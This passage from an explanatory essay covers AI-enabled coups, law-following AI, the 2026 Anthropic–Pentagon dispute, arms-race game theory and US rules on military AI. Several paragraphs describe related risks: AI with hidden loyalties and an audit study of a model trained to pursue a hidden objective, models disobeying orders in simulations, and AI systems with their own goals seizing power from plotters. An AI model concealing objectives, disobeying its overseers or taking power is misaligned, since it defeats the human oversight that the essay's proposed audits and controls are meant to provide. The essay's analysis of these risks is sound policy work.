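A dictator's death can change a regime's policies. After Stalin died in March 1953, the new Soviet leaders freed more than a million prisoners within months. Machines programmed to obey a named heir could prevent a struggle for power, but they would not make the heir continue the dead ruler's policies. Francisco Franco, the Spanish dictator, chose Juan Carlos as his successor, but after Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos helped turn Spain into a democracy. To prevent such a change, a dictator would have to let the machines enforce fixed instructions on the heir too. North Korea, however, has passed power from father to son twice without AI.

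### Existential or only terrible?

Ord's examples of existential catastrophe include a permanent and dystopian dictatorship, as Bales notes, so the word "permanent" carries much of the weight. If a regime has the same chance h of falling each year, its chance of surviving for T years is

(1 − h)ᵀ

A regime with a 5% annual chance of falling has less than a 1% chance of lasting a century. If AI reduces the annual chance to 0.1%, the regime has a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, but almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. Such a regime would be one of the worst things ever to happen, yet humanity could still have most of its future ahead of it after the regime fell.

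The result changes if the regime keeps getting more secure. If its annual chance of falling starts at 1% and halves every decade, as it improves its surveillance and removes its last opponents, its chance of never falling is about 82%. The existential version of the argument therefore depends on a dictatorship whose chance of falling keeps shrinking towards zero, not just a very stable one. Nobody has shown that AI would have this effect over centuries, during which technology, the climate and the ruler's own aims could all change.

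The regime would also have to cover all or most of the world. North Korea's government has lasted since 1948 and is terrible for its people, but it doesn't control the rest of humanity. Several AI-supported dictatorships that divided the world between them could meet the definition, as could one that conquered the others. A permanent ruler who let people live well might not meet it, even if the arrangement was unjust.

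### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If the danger is that AI systems will obey whoever controls them, one remedy is to design them to refuse some orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) contrasts two kinds of AI agent that are loyal to the person they work for. An "AI henchman" breaks the law for that person whenever it expects to get away with it, while a law-following AI refuses to break the law.

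O'Keefe and colleagues point out that human officials have personal reasons to refuse illegal orders. An officer who carries one out may go to prison, as South Korean officials have. An AI agent has no career or freedom to lose, and its only reason to obey the law would be to keep its boss out of trouble. They therefore want governments to bar AI agents from sensitive posts, including military ones, unless someone has demonstrated that the agents rigorously follow the law. Language models can already read and reason about laws, though not perfectly, so engineers would not have to translate each statute into code.

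O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that banning AI agents from government would be wise, though they take no firm position. With a ban, the state would miss out on cheaper and better services. It may also need trusted AI to supervise other AI, and foreign rivals may not adopt a similar ban.

An immediate legal difficulty is that laws bind persons, and AI agents aren't persons. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling today's AI to follow the law with telling cows to do so, and proposes giving AI agents legal duties without rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a parallel in Spanish law, which has a category for entities without legal personality.

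Deciding whose interpretation of the law the machine should follow is much harder. If it relies on its own, it may reach a bizarre conclusion and act on it. If it predicts what a court would decide, it will have little case law to draw on, because many rules that bind a president never come before a court. It would also have to disregard the chance that a bribed judge or a presidential pardon would spare someone punishment, since neither makes the act legal. The American president has the authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, but if the machine accepts the president's interpretation, a legal memo could be enough to authorise a coup. The dispute over the word "hostilities" suggests how loosely such memos can interpret the law.

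Giving the courts the final word concentrates power in a different way, since a single district judge could change the behaviour of every government system at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges randomly chosen from around the country, but they leave many of these questions open. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without seeking a consensus.

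The historical refusals show another weakness in the proposal. The colonel in Seoul turned the helicopters away because their mission was unclear, not because it was illegal. Yoon's declaration seemed to have a legal basis on paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea*, so a machine that checked only for illegality might have let the helicopters through. In East Germany, where the ruling party controlled the law, a law-following machine might have broken up the march. The proposal protects people best when a country has good laws and its ruler openly breaks them, and less well when the ruler changes the laws first.

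### The danger in a machine that can refuse

Governments have good reason to fear military systems that can refuse unlawful orders, because those systems can also refuse lawful ones. An invading army might feed a defender's drones false evidence that the invaders' command post was a hospital, and the drones would hold their fire. Models have already disobeyed orders in simulations, such as those by Xu and colleagues.

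Part of the answer is to limit what the system may do when it refuses an order. It could decline to act and report the order to someone outside the chain of command, but it would have no permission to do anything else, such as arrest the person who gave the order. If this restriction works, it prevents the system from staging its own coup in the name of the law. It doesn't help when failing to act would be disastrous, as it would be during a real missile attack.

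Someone also has to decide who can override a refusal. If the president can do it alone, the safeguard fails in the case it was designed for. If nobody can, one software error may leave an elected government unable to defend the country. Requiring a second signature, perhaps from a judge or a legislative committee, seems a reasonable compromise for deploying forces at home, where an hour's delay is usually tolerable. It would be a poor rule for air defence, which has to respond much faster.

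A plotter who relies on AI systems built to obey unconditionally could still lose control of them. One commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a person who seized power through AI would have to trust it completely and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. If the systems had goals of their own, the plotter would have made it very easy for them to take power. Plotters who understood this might hesitate, but people who attempt coups tend not to be cautious.

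### Divided control and independent audits

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. This resembles counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets up presidential guards or militarised police outside the army's command. Erica De Bruin (2018) used data from many countries and sixteen case studies in *Preventing Coups d'état*, and found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist rather than by making it harder for the forces to coordinate.

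That finding casts doubt on the hope that two fleets of drones will check each other, because drones don't fear losing their jobs to a rival force. Their human commanders might, so dividing control would work only if those commanders were real rivals with something to lose, and if their machines obeyed them rather than a common supplier with a hidden agenda. De Bruin's later book, as summarised in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), argues that counterbalancing also breeds resentment that can provoke new coup attempts, and makes it more likely that an attempt turns into civil war. Two automated forces could fight such a war very quickly.

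Audits are the main proposed defence against hidden loyalties, and there is some evidence that they can work. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. So a government that buys a system without the right to look inside it, as often happens with military software, may be unable to audit it properly. The test was also easier than a real case in one respect, because the teams knew there was something to find. A plotter would hide the loyalty from the methods auditors were likely to use, and might have friends among the auditors.

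When only a few people can use the strongest AI systems, the remedy is to share access with others, such as the legislature, the courts and outside researchers. This spreads power, but it also gives dangerous abilities, including hacking, to more people who might misuse or lose them. Sharing with a few vetted institutions is probably better than either exclusive access or wide sharing, although someone has to do the vetting.

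### What would still stand in a plotter's way

Machines need electricity, spare parts, software updates and people to repair them. A ruler who has replaced the army with machines still depends on technicians, who could go on strike. This is a strong reason to doubt that such a regime could last, at least until machines also do the repairs, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could seize power. The Moscow coup was over in three days and South Korea's martial law in six hours, while a fleet of drones could probably operate for weeks on stored parts. By then the technicians would face Singh's coordination game, and many might join the side that seemed to have won.

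Other countries and agencies will also have AI. Inside a country, this could stop a coup if the police, the courts and the opposition have systems nearly as good as the plotters'. Foreign rivals offer less protection to the citizens of any one country, because governments have long traded with dictatorships instead of removing them. They mainly make it difficult for one group to rule the world. Bales observes that even after the Cold War, when the United States was at its most dominant, other states and companies remained strong enough to check it. Rivalry can also bring down a regime that governs badly, as when Argentina's military rulers lost power after losing the Falklands War in 1982. Rivalry is a good reason to doubt that one group will rule everywhere forever, but it also pushes governments to automate their forces, which makes a coup at home easier.

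Nobody has yet carried out a coup in which AI took the place of soldiers, and coups in rich, long-established democracies are rare even with soldiers. That record suggests that such countries have defences that don't depend on any one unit refusing orders, including courts, elections and a public that expects the law to apply. In Seoul, citizens and lawmakers mattered at least as much as the colonel. But the record comes entirely from a time when plotters needed people to carry out a coup. Parliament's vote ended martial law in South Korea because soldiers, police and officials accepted it. A South Korean president had ignored a similar vote in 1952, according to I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*.

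## Why do governments and companies keep deploying AI they call dangerous?

One reason governments and companies deploy AI they consider dangerous is that each fears what will happen if it holds back and its rivals don't. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, observe that the United States and China both recognise the risks of advanced AI but worry that restraint would give the other a strategic advantage.

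### The security dilemma

When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours can't be sure the weapons are only for defence, so they arm too, and everyone ends up less safe. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can happen even if nobody wants a war. Military AI makes it worse because software is hard to see. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not whether its drones wait for a person's order.

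A game with invented payoffs shows why a state might deploy AI it calls dangerous. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to deploy a military AI system or hold back. Higher numbers are better, and B's payoffs mirror A's.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff | A's payoff with a shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 3 | 3 |
| Restrain | Deploy | 1 | −0.5 |
| Deploy | Restrain | 4 | 2.5 |
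| Deploy | Deploy | 2 | −1 |

Without the shared danger, A does better by deploying, whether or not B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If B deploys, A gets 2 by deploying and 1 by holding back. B reasons in the same way, so both deploy and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

The last column adds a disaster that would hurt both states, such as an accidental war. If one state deploys, each loses 1.5 points in expected damage (the size of the disaster multiplied by its chance), and if both deploy, each loses 3. A now does better by showing restraint, whether B also shows restraint (3 beats 2.5) or deploys (−0.5 beats −1).

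The states choose according to what they believe, however. Deploying gains a state 1 point whatever its rival does and, if the danger is real, adds 1.5 points to its own expected losses. A state that puts the chance of the danger being real at q therefore restrains only if

1.5 × q > 1

or, in other words, if q is above two-thirds. Suppose the danger is real and A believes in it, but B doesn't. A restrains and ends up with −0.5, while B deploys and gets 2.5, thinking it has 4. A warning that convinces only one side leaves that side worse off than its rival.

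Even states that don't believe in a shared danger can agree to hold back from deploying AI, provided they can catch each other cheating soon enough. Suppose there is no shared danger, and two states that hold back for ten years each get 3 points a year, or 30 in all. A state that secretly deploys gets 4 points a year until its rival finds out, after which both deploy and get 2 points a year each. The cheat's ten-year total is 22 if the rival finds out after one year and 34 if it takes seven. A state gains from cheating only if it stays hidden for more than five years.

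Companies face a similar choice. A company can sincerely call its product dangerous and still sell it, reasoning that a rival would sell something similar anyway. Holding back would then lose it business and prevent little of the harm. This reasoning may be correct for each company individually, but every company can apply it to the others, and then none of them holds back.

### Anthropic's two limits

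In 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from its largest possible customer, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The undisputed facts are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department had used Claude since 2024, under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department accepted these terms, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

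These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department by email that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain a shopping record, a car's location and a public post. It never had enough staff to combine such data into a file on every citizen, but AI could do it.

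The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mostly about who had the authority to rule out these uses.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said many other vendors had never raised them, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential. Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

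The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to comply. About an hour later, Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the department's case against Anthropic, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The armed forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

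### Two courts, two answers

The government had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the designation under a 2010 law | The designation under a 2018 law |
| First ruling | 26 March, for Anthropic | 8 April, refused to suspend the designation |
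| Main ruling | 27 August, measures unlawful | 25 September, designation lawful, by two votes to one |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memorandum had warned of "backdoors" through which Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle, but the government later backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining claim was that it couldn't trust the company, which Lin found hard to reconcile with their continuing contract talks and their cooperation on Anthropic's new model, Mythos. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that the ruling leaves the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

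The appeals judges in Washington gave the government much more latitude. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

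Judges have drawn opposite conclusions from the fact that nobody fully understands these models. Lin reasoned that if every model is a black box, that is no reason to single out Anthropic's. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in Washington, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and suggested that its unpredictability helped justify Hegseth's decision. If Rao's reasoning prevails, AI's opacity will not only hide military decisions from overseers but also give judges a reason to defer to the officials who make them.

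On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling forbids the wider campaign against the company.

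That campaign may have been narrower in law than on social media. Hegseth's announcement banned "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. But the government's lawyers later told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

### What one company's refusal achieved

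Anthropic restrained itself on its own, and its rival OpenAI took the business, announcing an agreement to provide AI to the Pentagon on the day the government broke with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the agreement's "safety layer" as "safety theater". Google and Elon Musk's xAI had also held Pentagon agreements, worth up to $200 million each, since July 2025. In January 2026, Hegseth began requiring every departmental contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use", which makes it hard for any supplier to add limits like Anthropic's.

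The refusal therefore did little to reduce the military's access to AI. It did persuade some employees of rivals OpenAI and Google, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Anthropic also kept some influence because its technology was hard to replace. According to news reports in the district court's record, the National Security Agency began using Mythos in April, less than two months after Trump's order.

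### Who should decide what the armed forces may do with AI?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Hegseth wrote that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the destiny of the armed forces. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. There is also a practical worry, because officers under attack can't wait for a company's permission. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders wanted the department to phone them whenever it needed an exception. And if suppliers may set such limits, another company could set one that Anthropic's supporters might hate, such as forbidding the armed forces to use its model in defence of Taiwan.

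Anthropic's best argument is that it never claimed the right to command anyone. Amodei said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons was no more an attempt to take command than an aircraft maker's warning of structural failure above a certain speed. The comparison fits surveillance less well, because Anthropic's objection to it was largely moral. But a private firm, like a citizen, can decline to help with something it considers wrong.

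The two sides clashed more than these arguments required. The government can decide what its forces do, and a company can decide what to sell, as long as the government buys elsewhere when they disagree, which the Pentagon could have done in February.

A company's refusal is still a weak substitute for democratic oversight. Anthropic can't inspect, correct or stop what the armed forces do with Claude. Its leaders don't answer to voters, and they could drop the two remaining limits as they dropped the others. A law against both uses would bind every supplier and the department itself, and it would still apply if a company's management changed.

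The refusal did prompt real oversight. The lawsuits forced the department to produce emails and memoranda that the public would otherwise not have seen, and judges examined its reasons. The 2010 law also required Hegseth to notify committees of Congress, although his letters left out which milder measures the department had considered. In this respect Anthropic acted more like a whistleblower than a regulator. Whistleblowers are useful only if somebody with authority acts on what they reveal, and for these two uses that would have to be Congress.

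### Limits that rivals could share

By the end of the year, the two companies that had competed for the Pentagon's business were discussing limits that both might accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, started the exchange on 22 November with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's record. The record showed competitors where OpenAI stood, but Pachocki considered shared safety measures more urgent.

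To calculate perplexity, researchers look at the probability p that a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. The loss L is the average of −ln p, and

perplexity = eᴸ

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as safety techniques and human capabilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even an AI with the right goals if it were far beyond their understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence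 to Keep Humans in Control*). They "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up that control. They wanted the first check to test how well people can monitor a model, but did not say where the threshold lies or how to pass it (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

They argue for a joint agreement because, as in the game, a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. OpenAI also says it has paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that this set it back against its competitors. If so, companies sometimes hold back alone, at least for a while.

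Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, but sees problems with using loss as the measure. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, and push laboratories to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

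Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among models that anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perfectly enforced cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so two years of progress would take nearly four. The real delay would probably be shorter, because companies under a cap would try harder to improve their models in other ways.

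The exchange is still encouraging because it deals with both conditions for restraint. Senior people at two rivals have said publicly that they fear the same thing, and they have begun to publish numbers that could show whether each is keeping a promise. But so far the companies measure themselves, and their figures are comparable only if they test their models on the same text. The other leading developers, including the Chinese ones, would also have to join any agreement. Even then, it would limit how capable models become but not how armed forces use them, so a model well below the limits could still recommend the wrong building as a target.

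### Do democracies have to race?

According to a 2023 essay in Just Security, arms companies make three doubtful assumptions when they argue that democracies must keep up with authoritarian states.

One claim is that AI will decide a war between powers of similar strength. When the essay appeared, armed forces had not widely adopted machine learning for fighting, and companies made bold claims about Ukraine without giving figures. Later events have weakened this part of the critique. American forces have since used Maven in a large campaign against Iran. The essay had also proposed jamming as a cheap defence against AI, but guidance software helps Ukrainian drones hit their targets after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Iran was much weaker than the United States, however, so that campaign is poor evidence about a war with China.

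The essay also disputes the assumption that AI makes war more humane, because control and military advantage conflict. Software that needs a person's approval before every action can't act at machine speed, and software that behaves predictably can't surprise the enemy. A pilot has less control over ten autonomous drones than over one. This is the essay's best point, because a country that races for the full advantage has to give up some of the control that was supposed to make its AI better than an enemy's.

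The third assumption is that a democracy can easily contain the dangers of its own military AI. According to the essay, containing them would require audits, large reforms of the armed forces, and testing methods that didn't yet exist. The Anthropic dispute supports this view, since the Pentagon was demanding to use Claude for any lawful purpose before Congress had settled what the law should allow.

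The strongest argument for deployment is that restraint would give authoritarian states the advantage. The US National Security Commission on AI, a government panel, called facing an enemy's AI without any of one's own "an invitation to disaster". A democracy that lost a major war could also lose its legislature, courts and free press, and a victorious dictatorship with advanced AI might be very hard to remove.

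The game can include this fear. Suppose that being the only one to restrain is worth −2 instead of 1, because it risks conquest. After subtracting the shared danger, A gets −3.5 if it restrains alone and −1 if both deploy. A should now deploy if B does, but restraint is still better if B restrains, by 3 to 2.5. If p is the chance that B restrains, A does better by restraining only when

3p − 3.5(1 − p) > 2.5p − (1 − p)

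which means that p must be above five-sixths, or about 83%. Few governments are that sure of a rival's intentions. The reply is therefore a good argument against restraining alone and on trust, but it is also an argument for finding ways to check what the rival is doing, since both sides would still prefer joint restraint.

The argument that countries must race also applies only to uses of AI that affect the balance of power. A ban on autonomous weapons might weaken a country in a war with China, but a ban on mass surveillance of its own citizens would weaken it much less. The argument therefore supports the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons far better than its objection to the limit on mass surveillance.

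Kritski and Almeida hope that fear of military AI will bring rivals to an agreement, as international alarm about germ warfare helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. That treaty banned the weapons but required no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

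## What rules bind military AI, and can anyone enforce them?

A state that suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A rule on military AI can also fail for lack of checks or penalties, so it helps to ask whom each rule binds, what it forbids, who checks compliance, and what happens if someone breaks it.

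| Rule | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Every state | Attacks on civilians, and attacks without feasible checks on the target | The attacker's own lawyers, sometimes UN investigators | Prosecution, rarely |
| Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons | The Pentagon | Weapons that don't allow "appropriate" human judgment | Pentagon officials | Whatever the Pentagon decides |
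| Senate committee's draft defence bill | The Pentagon, if the bill becomes law | The same, plus AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons | The Pentagon's testing office, and Congress through reports | Congress can cut funding |
| EU AI Act and Council of Europe convention | Nobody, if the use is purely military | Nothing military | Nobody | Nothing |
| US-China statements of November 2026 | Nobody, legally | Military AI decisions without humans, by one American account | Nobody | Nothing specified |

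The law of war applies to AI as it does to any other means of fighting. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether each new weapon would be lawful. The United States never joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. States conduct these reviews themselves and seldom publish them. The International Criminal Court can prosecute war crimes, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members. After the strike on the school at Minab, a UN mission could report its findings but could not put anyone on trial.

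### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also pass rigorous hardware and software tests. Some need senior officials' approval before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

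The directive doesn't define "appropriate". Suppose one officer confirms each vehicle before a drone attacks it, while another sends 20 drones into an area ten kilometres square for two hours to destroy anything their software classifies as a tank. Both could comply, because the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and the second officer also exercised judgment in choosing the place, the time and the kind of target.

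American officials have defended this flexibility by arguing, reasonably, that the right amount of judgment varies between weapons. When a ship's gun has seconds to stop a missile, there is no time for someone to approve each shot, so a definition strict enough for attacks on a town would outlaw the gun. But the Pentagon could set different standards for different cases, such as requiring a named person to confirm every target in a populated area. As long as there is only one undefined standard, legislators will find it very hard to show that an officer fell below it.

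*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. A Senate bill, S. 4656, would define the term in law to include weapons that choose their own targets while an operator supervises, according to the text published by the U.S. Congress.

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines and any system that is not a weapon. The last exclusion probably matters most. Software that recommends targets is not a weapon, so a decision-support system such as Maven appears to fall outside the directive, although it may influence far more deaths than today's autonomous weapons do. The directive would not have required anyone to update the database entry for the school at Minab. The directive also binds only the Pentagon, not the CIA, which has flown its own armed drones.

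A president can have the directive rewritten. On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). The order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and requires annual reviews after that (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*). The order also sets some limits, including a ban on using AI for unlawful surveillance. According to a commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems.

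The Pentagon must tell Congress about such changes but does not need its approval. An earlier law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive. The defence act for fiscal 2026 also requires it to report each waiver, with a description of the weapon, the reasons and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The act became law on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. To stop a waiver, Congress would still have to pass a law or withhold money.

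### The Senate committee's draft

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put firmer rules into law. It added them to its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy, and approved the draft by 18 votes to 9. The rules would require commanders and operators to have "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists what this would mean in practice:

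- People must be able to supervise a system, intervene in what it is doing and shut it down.
- A fail-safe must let them take manual control.
- The system must give its controllers enough data to monitor it.
- It must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The Pentagon must keep an incident repository, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI must not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

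The two record-keeping requirements look the most useful because they would produce evidence that overseers now lack. Near misses are especially informative because if one dangerous malfunction in 50 kills someone, investigators who look only at deaths miss 49 chances to find the fault. Congress would see some of this evidence, since the Pentagon would have to report incidents and share details of its safety tests, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

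The requirement for a way to shut a system down is harder to apply. A pilot in Ukraine can't stop a drone once jamming has cut the link. A strict reading would require such a drone to break off its attack when it loses contact, which would remove most of its advantage. A loose reading, which the Pentagon would probably prefer, would require only that the pilot could have stopped the drone before the link was cut.

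The draft keeps the directive's central weakness. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, as NOTUS points out, doesn't explain what that judgment would look like. It would, however, extend the requirement to AI used to plan attacks, which the directive seems to leave out. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the amendment behind these rules, from Senator Mark Kelly, would in effect override Trump's order. This is only partly true, because a president could no longer delete the requirement for human judgment, but the Pentagon could still decide that very little judgment was appropriate.

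The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, voted against the whole bill, objecting to its $1.15 trillion cost and to Trump's defiance of Congress in going to war with Iran.

The nuclear ban is the clearest rule in the draft, but it is narrow. AI could not decide to launch, but it could still assess a warning, summarise the evidence for the president or help choose targets. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. The nuclear ban deals with only part of the first of the six routes to nuclear war that Maas and colleagues describe. It would still be worth having, because one president's promise doesn't bind the next.

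The draft would make the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for checking most of these systems and showing that they work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Yet the Pentagon's budget request for the same year proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, and Hegseth had already halved its staff.

The bill could also create a conflict of interest, because an officer whose job is to get drones into service quickly would help decide whether they were ready. It would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a summary by the Senate Armed Services Committee. The command's leader would be the main authority for operational tests of those systems, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk.

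### What survived until December

The House of Representatives passed its own bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* shows no vote by the full Senate on the draft its committee had approved, so negotiators worked from that draft and the House bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the result on 8 December.

It is not yet clear which of the Senate's AI rules survived. The opening parts of the negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), deal with procurement, research and testing. Among their sections are:

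- the deputy directors of the testing office and the availability of its annual reports;
- a repository for tests and evaluations;
- autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels;
- standards for autonomous defences against small drones.

None of the section headings in those parts mentions human judgment, records of target selection, military AI incidents or nuclear launch. Negotiators may have kept those rules in a later part of the bill. In its own draft, the House Armed Services Committee put an update of policy on autonomous systems in section 1513, well after the parts on procurement and research. It's also unclear from the heading about the testing office whether the office will keep its money.

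Committee approval did not guarantee that a provision would stay in the defense bill. Negotiators removed provisions to integrate the American and Israeli militaries more closely, according to *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say* (Zengerle, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's one-page summary, *FY27 NDAA*, mentions autonomous systems only as a technology that the bill will accelerate.

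On 9 December, Congress still had to pass the bill before leaving for the year, according to Easley (2026) in *Senate Removes Expanded US Military Cooperation With Israel From NDAA*. The bill could move quickly, since the previous year's negotiators also published their text on 8 December and Trump signed it ten days later.

The Pentagon is going ahead with its Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September and wants to begin operating by October 2027. Creating such a command requires a law, but according to an internal memo of 30 November, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't provide one (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). This might be legal, since a secretary can already reassign many powers, but it would let the Pentagon build much of the organisation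 before Congress had agreed to it. The Senate has some leverage because it has to confirm four-star commanders. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

### Where Europe's AI laws stop

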